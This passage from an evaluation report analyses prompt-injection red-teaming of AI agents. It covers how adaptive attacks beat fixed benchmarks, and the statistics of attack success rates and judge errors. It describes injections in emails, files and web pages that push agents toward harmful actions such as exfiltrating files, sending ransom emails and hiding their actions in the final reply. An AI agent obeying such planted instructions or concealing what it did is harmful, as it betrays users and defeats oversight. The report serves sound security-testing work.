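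Singapore's main response is the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, announced in May 2026, which will recognise testing firms that show technical competence. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let firms prove their competence, independence and consistent methods. Accreditation could help a bank avoid an incompetent supplier, but outsiders still couldn't check a particular result unless the supplier published enough detail about the attacks and how often they succeeded.

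Another objection to custom tests is that their results can't be compared between applications. If one chatbot resists 95% of attacks written for a bank and another resists 90% of attacks written for an airport, nobody can say which is more secure. PRISM Eval found no standard benchmark or accepted threshold for public chatbots, and AIDX had trouble interpreting Fourtitude's attack success rate without something to compare it with.

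Testers can compare results by changing one thing and keeping the prompts the same. AIDX compared Fourtitude's chatbot with its underlying model this way. In *AGILTrust*, AIDX ran the same tests with two commercial filters, from Amazon Web Services and Virtue AI. These comparisons are enough for many design decisions, but an outsider can't use them to rank the application against its competitors.

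IMDA hopes that shared benchmarks for particular sectors and cultures will eventually make it possible to rank applications. Until then, a common public test set can provide a limited comparison, with the custom results reported separately. A bank choosing between two suppliers can compare them better by writing one set of attack goals and running it on both products, with the same fictional clients and permissions. It can then give the same red teamers equal time with each product.

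## Do benchmark scores predict how an application fares against a targeted attacker?

Suppose a developer reports that its model resists 99% of the attacks in a public benchmark. A bank planning to build an assistant on the model might conclude that a fraudster will rarely succeed, that the model is safer than one that resists 95%, and that the assistant will be about as hard to attack as the model. People often treat these three claims as one when they argue about benchmarks, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

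### Does a good score mean few successful attacks?

CAISI published an early test of this question in January 2025, using an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute red teamed the agent to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks in the simulated office workspace, then measured them on held-out tasks. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

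The 81% would be hard to interpret without the held-out tasks, because red teamers who practise on a task can end up with wording that suits one particular email or file, and a real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask the agent to do. The attacks also worked when CAISI tried them in AgentDojo's bank, travel and Slack settings, which have different tools and data. The red teamers had tailored them to the model rather than to the setting. A fraudster might therefore be able to practise on the same model elsewhere and target the bank's assistant only once the attack was ready.

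That model is now two years old. Newer ones can do very well against fixed attacks but often do much worse once the attacker can revise them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models, using injections collected mostly from live web pages that a browser agent had read. In each of 1,024 tasks, an agent first faced the original injection. If that failed, a program rewrote the injection based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 tries in all.

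| Model behind the agent | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the goal was to change the agent's answer | After revision, when the goal was to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 97.00% | 91.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 40.57% | 7.90% |
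| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 98.00% | 82.13% |

Part of the increase comes from having 64 tries instead of one. If runs are independent, repeating the original injection 64 times would succeed on at most

$$1-(1-0.0049)^{64} \approx 27\%$$

of GPT-5.5's tasks. The attacker reached 65%, so revision clearly helped. For Sonnet 5 the same calculation gives 73%, far above the 31% that the attacker achieved, so the comparison can't show how much revision added. The goal also matters. A fraudster who needs the agent to send a message or move money would have had a much harder time with Sonnet 5 than one who only wanted a misleading answer.

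Developers have begun to publish both benchmark and red-teaming results for the same model. Anthropic did so in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan ran a fixed set of 1,804 indirect injections from its competitions, and an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success, or 0.3% in the coding scenarios alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, then had 200 tries at each of 40 other coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the scenarios. A stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 scenarios.

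Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios. With no held-out tasks, the result is less informative than CAISI's about an attacker who doesn't know the target. It is more relevant to an attacker who can open an account and practise for weeks, although repeated attempts would also give the bank more chances to notice.

Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM (2026) found a smaller gap for the kind of attack their defence was meant to stop. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, they trained two small models to carry out only the instructions that a prompt explicitly points to and to treat everything else as data. On two fixed benchmarks of indirect injection, attacks succeeded between 0.02% and 5.6% of the time, compared with 53% to 100% for conventionally trained versions.

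IBM's security team then attacked the models with about 15,000 prompts that a program had derived from 808 originals. The paper reports these results as robustness, which is 100% minus the ASR. Converted to ASRs, they look like this:

| Type of attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 15.4% | 20.2% |
| Direct injection | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| Conversation of up to 20 turns | 72.0% | 63.0% |

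Only the indirect row can be compared with the fixed benchmarks, and even that row used different prompts. The defence offers little protection against a direct attack, because the attacker is then the user whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Only the conversations were adaptive, with another model writing each new turn. A company that saw only the benchmark figures could easily have missed that the models were still weak against hostile users.

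Defences added to existing models show the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each of several defences. From fixed to adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical set. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a defence called SnapGuard let through 15.9% of fixed attacks on a browser agent and 80.6% of adaptive ones.

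Adaptive attacks don't always do better than standard ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that operates outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. According to the paper, this may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because the test used only one handcrafted attack on one weak model.

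*AutoDojo* (2026) explains how an adaptive attack can do worse than the original injections. Its program had to write new injections and couldn't reuse the originals, whereas a real attacker can keep whatever works. The program's subtler wording sometimes worked less well than a blunt command. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence, the automated attacker never succeeded against most of the systems tested, so it had no successful attempts to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attacks.

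A low attack success rate in an adaptive test means little unless the attacker has succeeded against some other target. A bank could ask its supplier to run the same attacker on a version of the assistant with the safeguards switched off. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the full assistant is almost no evidence that the safeguards work.

A bad score on a fixed benchmark is easier to interpret than a good one, because a targeted attacker can use the benchmark's attacks too. A good score shows only that those attacks rarely work. An attacker who has many tries and gets useful feedback may still succeed most of the time.

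### Do scores put systems in the right order?

A bank choosing between two models may not need accurate attack success rates, as long as benchmark scores show which model is harder to attack. The best evidence that scores can show this comes from a Gray Swan competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, they could plant text in one place, such as an email or a code file, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, they also had to make the agent's final reply hide what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

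Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This asymmetry supports using scores to rank models. If attacks that beat a strong model usually beat weaker ones too, most reasonable sets of attacks should give a similar order, whereas if each model had its own unrelated weaknesses, the order would depend on which attacks a tester chose. The order in the second test was much like that in the competition, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The two orders aren't independent, since the second test reused attacks from the competition. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, also thinks such comparisons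 can help users choose a model.

The same asymmetry limits how much assurance a fixed score can give. Opus 4.5 would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made only from the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, yet participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Participants also kept finding successful attacks at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

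Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had failed on every closed-weight model, which helps limit misuse. But a company that runs them on an application built on one of those models should expect nearly all of them to fail, however insecure the application is.

The competition is a limited guide to real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to discover or guess much of this. The agent also had only one turn to respond, so participants couldn't build up an attack over a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within one turn. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over attempts by both novices and experts, and a skilled attacker could succeed against Opus 4.5 much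 more than 0.5% of the time.

Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. But most models drew between 130 and 160 participants, who didn't know which model was which, and models with more attackers didn't clearly have higher rates. The large differences between models are therefore probably real. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, so the ranking might be different for products that use it.

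Other studies found that fixed attacks ranked models badly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the rank correlation between attack success rates before and after the injections were revised was only about 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The original injections succeeded on five of GPT-5.5's 1,024 tasks and six of Kimi K2's. After revision, the success rates against the two models differed by 30 percentage points. A fixed set of attacks can barely distinguish between models when its success rates against all of them are close to zero.

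*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a set of direct injections, then let an attacking program refine each one based on the agent's response. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes on the fixed prompts, 21.7%, but its rate rose to 39.1% on the refined ones, and it dropped to fourth place. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 32.6% to 19.6%, tying Claude Opus 4.6 for first place. The rank correlation between the fixed and refined results is about 0.32. The published percentages imply only 46 tasks, so some of the changes could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, which leaves a little doubt about the Claude results.

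Anthropic's figures also give different rankings depending on the test. The fixed set covers several kinds of task and the Shade tests cover only coding, which could explain some of the difference, but the two Shade attackers also produce different rankings from each other.

| Model | Fixed set: chance of a success within 15 tries | First Shade attacker: share of attempts that succeed | Stronger Shade attacker: share of attempts that succeed |
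|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Of the three models, Opus 5 did best against the first Shade attacker and worst against the stronger one. A bank deciding between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 for a coding agent would choose differently depending on how skilled an attacker it expected. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than all three against both versions of Shade.

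Even the setting where Fable 5.1 was weakest differed between the tests. In the fixed set, an attacker with 15 tries was more likely to succeed when the agent controlled a computer through its screen (4.1%) than when it wrote code (0.3%). Shade succeeded in only 0.07% of its attempts in the screen-control scenarios, and far more often in the coding scenarios. Someone who used the fixed-set results to decide where to focus red teaming would have wrongly prioritized screen control over coding.

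Rankings also reversed in the smaller studies. IBM's larger model did better than the smaller one on both fixed benchmarks but worse against the security team's indirect attacks. Among the defences for browser agents, SnapGuard did far better than DeAction against fixed attacks (15.9% to 70.4%, where lower is better) but slightly worse against adaptive ones (80.6% to 74.1%).

Gray Swan's fixed set, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use in their own reports according to *AutoPI*, is also flawed as a ranking because competition participants tailor their attacks to the models in front of them. Anthropic points out that those models then tend to do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't in the competition, and it now reports results only for models that weren't. A newer model may therefore look more secure partly because nobody has yet written attacks for it.

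The score also changes with the version of the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 system card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. Anthropic had also changed which safety filters were running, so the changes to the test may not account for the whole difference.

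Benchmark scores are useful for spotting large differences between models, such as one failing ten times as often as another on the same attacks, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two models that both resist nearly all of the attacks. Many buyers of leading models will face that choice.

### Does a model's score carry over to an application?

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents b3, a benchmark that tests models in ten simulated applications, such as a travel planner, a legal assistant and an investment adviser. Lakera, the company behind PINT, designed it with the UK AI Security Institute. For each application, the designers captured everything the model would receive at one moment, including the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents, and left a place to insert the attack. A tester can then change the model and keep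 everything else the same.

Each application has three versions. The first has only basic security instructions, and the second has a stricter system prompt and, in some cases, more harmless data around the attack. The third adds a check in which the same model judges its own output. The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. They produced 194,331 different attacks, from which Bazinska and colleagues kept 210 that worked best across seven models. A model $m$ receives the score

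$$V(m)=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} s_k(a,t),$$

where $t$ runs over the 30 versions, $a$ over the 21 attacks for that application and $k$ over five repeated runs. The value $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the attack achieved its goal, so $V$ isn't quite an ASR.

Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure in all three versions, and the best and worst models stayed fairly consistent as the defences changed. The rankings varied much more with the type of task. A model might do well at keeping its instructions secret but badly at resisting instructions in a document to misuse a tool. Bazinska and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a model for a specific use.

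The designers also replaced the ten applications with ten others and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.75. When they adapted the attacks back to the original applications, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.57. This suggests that the quality of the attacks mattered more than the choice of applications, which is relevant to the public version of b3 because the designers removed the strongest attacks from it. The released attacks score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the real test.

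These results suggest that a model's rank carries over moderately well between simple applications. But b3 leaves out much of what surrounds a model in a real product. Like BIPIA, it skips retrieval and gives the model the malicious document directly. It also has no separate filters, and each test covers only one step.

The attacks that work best against a model can depend on its agent framework, the software that gives it tools and memory. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two frameworks. In OpenClaw, attacks hidden in add-on "skills" succeeded 55% of the time and attacks in emails 45%. In Nanobot, email attacks succeeded more often than skill attacks, at 62.5% against 50%. A bank that used the OpenClaw results to decide which inputs to guard first could have chosen wrongly for an assistant built with Nanobot. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*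 (2026) also found different risks when it ran Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and in a related framework.

Changing the framework doesn't always help. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested attacks on agents that operate Android apps, using a simple framework and one that added planning, memory and a component to check the agent's actions. With the same model, the richer framework didn't lower the attacks' success rate, which was 52.3% of the tasks the researchers could score. The paper notes that a framework that requires users to confirm important actions might behave differently.

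How an agent perceives its environment can also affect whether attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

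Safeguards can also change which model is the better choice. Against the stronger Shade attacker, without Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions, Sonnet 5 scored 19.47% and Fable 5.1 scored 56.87%, where lower is better. With the detectors on, Sonnet 5 scored 15.76% and Fable 5.1 scored 12.80%. Nobody could have predicted from the scores without detectors that the detectors would help Fable 5.1 so much more.

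An outer layer can make the model's own resistance almost irrelevant. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes a control layer that checks what an agent is trying to do. None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against any of the five models tested behind this layer, though the share of legitimate work the models finished ranged from 23.4% to 61.4% on one measure. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a model followed the injected instruction in about a third of cases, but the controls around it stopped every attack. An application can therefore resist a benchmark's attacks even if its model scores poorly against them. However, the attacks in the *SecureGARD* test were fixed, so the results don't show what an attacker who studied the control layer could do.

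An application may also contain more than one model. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a request about cyberattacks or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On the fixed benchmark this made no visible difference, with ASRs of 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. With the stronger Shade attacker in the coding scenarios, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The filters may have sent the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 wouldn't necessarily have resisted them. Still, a customer who looked up only Fable 5.1's own resistance would not have learned that attacks could succeed through Opus 4.8.

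A model's skill at recognising attacks also doesn't show how it will behave during a task. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify web pages as safe or malicious, then gave them ordinary tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, it had correctly identified the page as an attack in the separate test. A bank could use a model with a high detection score to filter what reaches its assistant, but shouldn't assume that the same model would resist attacks if it were the assistant.

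Advai's view was that public benchmarks were only a weak indicator of the CheckMate service's robustness. The evidence above makes that view more plausible than the unpublished results alone could. A model's benchmark score is probably a reasonable way to rule out the weakest candidates, but the application still needs its own test.

### An experiment that would give better answers

None of these studies scored a range of complete applications on a public benchmark and then had people attack the same applications with a fixed budget. One such experiment could test all three claims.

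Suppose a testing body built six applications, such as a bank assistant, a travel agent and a coding tool, and ran each with five different models, making 30 combinations. It would first record each model's score by itself, then score all 30 combinations on the same public attacks. Red teamers who hadn't seen any of the scores would then attack each combination. They would have one specific goal, such as extracting a planted client record, with 300 attempts and four working days. The testing body would assign the combinations at random, because red teamers get better with practice and would otherwise do more damage to whichever application came last.

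The organisers would check whether the combinations that did best on the public set also resisted the red teamers. Suppose 12 combinations each let through less than 1% of the public attacks. If the red teamers extracted the record from nine of them, a good score would give little assurance against this sort of attacker. If they succeeded against only one, the result would be evidence against the critics of benchmarks.

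To check the ranking, the organisers could compare the order of the public scores with the number of attempts the red teamers needed before their first success. This would be especially useful for the best systems, where the existing evidence is weakest. At least two teams should attack each combination, since one team's results might depend on which tricks it knew.

A buyer could rely on benchmark scores when choosing a model if the model with the best score also did best in the bank assistant, the travel agent and the other four applications. If a different model did best in each application, the buyer would have to test the candidates inside its own product.

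The main obstacle is the labor required. Two teams of two specialists spending four days on each of 30 combinations would need 480 person-days. An automated attacker could do the testing with much less labor, but the results would apply only to that attacker, and the two versions of Shade show how much results can depend on the attacker. A compromise would be to run the automated attacker on all 30 combinations and have the specialists attack a random sample of six. The specialists' work would take 96 person-days and show whether their results match the automated attacker's.

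## What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rates are easy to misread, even from a well-run experiment like this, because they depend on what the testers count as an attempt and as a success. Two testers can watch the same attacks on the same models and publish rates that differ by a factor of four.

### Choosing what to count

The rate is a fraction:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{attempts that meet the success rule}}{\text{attempts counted}}.$$

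Testers have to choose both the numerator and the denominator of an attack success rate. In the Gray Swan competition, participants tried an attack in a chat, saw the agent's response, and could then submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. They used chats, which makes sense for estimating how often an attempt worked. The rate for submissions depends largely on how well participants could recognise a successful attack before submitting it.

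The same competition also produced three very different figures for each model.

| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Share of selected successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

A company that wants to know whether a large, determined group can break a model should look at the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. However, that share can only rise as people keep trying, and Gemini received about 19,600 attempts while Opus received 12,000. The success rate in the rerun depends on which attacks were selected, since every one of them had already succeeded against at least one model.

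The rule for what counts as a success affects the rate just as much. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the competition's conditions for the final reply, such as hiding the action. A bank that would lose money whether or not the reply disclosed the transfer should use the 16% figure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reported how many prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal (4 of 328, or 1.2%), but not how many responses were harmful. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to just over 1%. That share would be a better guide to users' own risk, because users receive individual responses.

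### Partial success, lost work and length of attack

An ordinary ASR counts each attempt as either a success or a failure. IMDA describes a graded measure, the attack success value, which measures how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. If an assistant reveals seven of the eight digits in a client's phone number, a strict rule records a failure, although the attacker has only ten numbers left to try. A graded score would record most of the leak. But an average score of 0.5 could mean that half the attempts extracted everything and the rest extracted nothing, or that every attempt extracted half, so testers should also publish the distribution of scores.

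IMDA also recommends measuring how well the application does its normal work with and without an attack. Suppose the bank assistant completes 90% of clients' requests normally and 60% when the incoming emails contain injections, while the ASR is 5%. Even if every successful attack also spoiled a client's request, the attacks disrupted at least another 25% of requests without achieving their goal. The result without an attack is also needed, because an assistant that normally completes only 20% of requests may resist attacks merely because it does very little.

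For conversations, testers can count the turns to the first unsafe response. The average can mislead if it leaves out conversations in which the application never failed. Suppose one assistant fails at the eighth turn in all ten test conversations, while another fails at the third turn in two conversations and never fails in the other eight. The averages are eight turns and three, so the second assistant looks weaker even though it fails far less often. Reporting the share of conversations that failed within 5, 10 and 20 turns avoids this problem.

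### What happens after repeated tries

Putting a published ASR into the earlier formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$ for $k$ tries, can give a badly wrong result. CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single try and 80% for at least one success in 25 tries. With $p=0.57$ and $k=25$, the formula gives almost exactly 100%.

The formula fails because 57% is an average over cases with very different chances of success. Suppose an attack works 71% of the time in four cases and never works in another, which averages to 57% for one try. After 25 tries, the attack will almost certainly have worked in the first four cases but not in the other, so the average is 80%. CAISI's results may not have followed this exact pattern, but success must have been concentrated in some cases, since all 25 tries failed in about a fifth of them.

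Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences directly. They give each harmful request its own chance of success and assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the success rate is then approximately

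$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When $\alpha$ is small, many requests have a chance close to zero, and the success rate rises slowly. The table uses $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, values from one of their simulations, which give an average chance of about 9%.

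| Tries per request | Success rate if every request has the same chance | Success rate if chances vary as in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

If the tries are independent, the simple formula gives the highest result possible for that average, whatever the mixture of chances, so it is useful as a ceiling but not as a forecast. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, while a simpler baseline was off by 12 points. Their model assumes that the attacker keeps drawing attempts from the same source, so it wouldn't predict the results of a fraudster who learns from each refusal.

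The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first try than one that makes small random changes to the text, but less often when each attack had 15 tries per request. A published ASR is therefore incomplete without the number of tries.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule than one success in many tries. It counts a request as a success only if all $k$ tries work. An attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three independent tries, but a 12.5% chance of working all three times. The first figure is more relevant to a fraudster who needs one client's record and can keep asking, and the second to a criminal who sends a single email to each of many companies and needs the attack to be reliable.

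### Which attacks succeed

CAISI's five tasks also differ greatly in the damage they would do. The mildest was to send a harmless email to an untrusted address. The most elaborate required the agent to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and email the user a ransom demand. The attack to steal files rarely succeeded, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because a single success would be serious. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed and also dangerous, since the program could enable further attacks.

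An average attack success rate (ASR) of 57% doesn't show which attacks succeeded or how much harm they would cause. Suppose one bank assistant sends harmless emails to strangers in 60% of attempts and never leaks a client record, while another leaks records in 60% of attempts and never sends the emails. Both have an average ASR of 30% across the two goals. The bank could multiply each rate by an estimated loss to get a single figure, but a table with one row for each attack goal would be easier to check.

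### When no attack succeeds

Suppose an application resists all 300 prompts in a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives $p \approx 1\%$, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For other test sizes, dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates the bound well. Kaur recommends publishing the bound instead of just reporting that no failures occurred. If an application resists all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%.

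The same reasoning shows why IMDA's 10,000 prompts are too few to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The tester needs

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n \ge 0.9999, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 92{,}100.$$

IMDA took the figure of 10,000 from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, in the AI Verify Foundation's report on its pilot. The article gives no calculation. Perhaps the number came from dividing 1 by 0.0001, which gives the number of prompts that would produce one failure on average. The pilot's testers mostly used a few hundred cases, so they would probably have missed a failure this rare.

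These bounds are too optimistic when prompts resemble one another. If testers build 300 prompts from 12 templates, with 25 prompts from each, an application that resists one version of a template will probably resist many of the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 reduces 300 prompts to the equivalent of about 88, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the published bound.

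A bound also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but not whether they resemble real attacks, because the queries came from people who were mostly using chatbots normally. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

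The bounds don't apply to a red teamer's attempts either, because they aren't a random sample. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, since each attempt depends on the previous ones. For a second trial, the bank would need another team to start over without knowing what the first team learned.

One failed campaign can still be good evidence that an assistant is strong if the team usually beats weak assistants and seldom beats strong ones. If the team would extract the client record from 90% of weak assistants and 10% of strong ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong assistant as against a weak one. A bank that had thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance that its assistant is weak from 50% to 10%. If the team would instead beat 85% of strong assistants, the chance falls only to 40%.

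Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a bank would struggle to obtain real ones. It could estimate the first by hiring the team to attack several versions of the assistant with known weaknesses. The second is harder to estimate, because the bank would need assistants it already had good reason to consider secure.

### How errors by the judge change the rate

All these calculations assume that the judge makes no errors. A judge's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real successes that it catches, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly passes. If $t$ is the true success rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the share of failures wrongly flagged, the observed rate $o$ is on average

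$$o=s\,t+f\,(1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a tester observes an ASR of 5% with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Then

$$t=\frac{0.05-0.03}{0.90-0.03}\approx 2.3\%.$$

About 23 of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The judge would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag 29 of the 977 failures, so more than half of the reported successes would be false, even though the judge sounds accurate.

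The correction is only as reliable as the estimates of the judge's errors. Suppose the tester checked the judge on 200 failed attacks and the judge wrongly flagged 6. Its estimated false-positive rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to over 6%. The corrected ASR could then be anything from zero to about 4%. When successes are rare, people should probably check every response the judge flags. They should also read a sample of the rest for successful attacks it missed.

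In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four judges the same 596 responses to score, and they produced very different attack success rates. Three people had labelled each response, and by majority vote about 45% of the responses were harmful. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and the last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR the judge would report |
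|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The last three are small, general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current leading model would probably do better. But the results show how a company could report 3% or 53% for the same responses. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation also depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Testers should keep both the same between rounds, or rescore the old responses whenever they change either one.

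Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision to remove false successes. This doesn't correct for successes the judge missed, as Gao acknowledges. For Qwen2.5-7B, it would lower the ASR from 8.4% to 7.9%, although the true rate was 45%. Also dividing by recall gives the right answer for these responses, but precision changes with the true success rate. The judge in the earlier example has a precision of 96% if 45% of attacks succeed, but only 41% if 2.3% do. A tester therefore can't apply the precision measured on a set with many successful attacks to an application that resists nearly all of them.

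In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 responses from models under attack, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automated judges did little better than chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding more judges wouldn't necessarily help.

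One of those four was the HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test. That test probably favours the classifier, because it used responses that the classifier's developers had collected to validate it. Schwinn and colleagues used only responses that another judge had already labelled harmful, rightly or wrongly, so they left out the refusals that any judge can recognise. The classifier's accuracy across a company's whole test would probably be well above 50%. But Schwinn and colleagues' result is more relevant to the doubtful responses, which largely determine the ASR of an application that usually refuses.

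The judge's errors can also make one attack look better than another, because false successes accumulate over many attempts. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on many random attempts had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

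Their human labels measured whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful. That may be reasonable for studying a model's willingness to help, but a bank would do better to check directly for a definite result, as AgentDojo does with payments.

### When two rates can be compared

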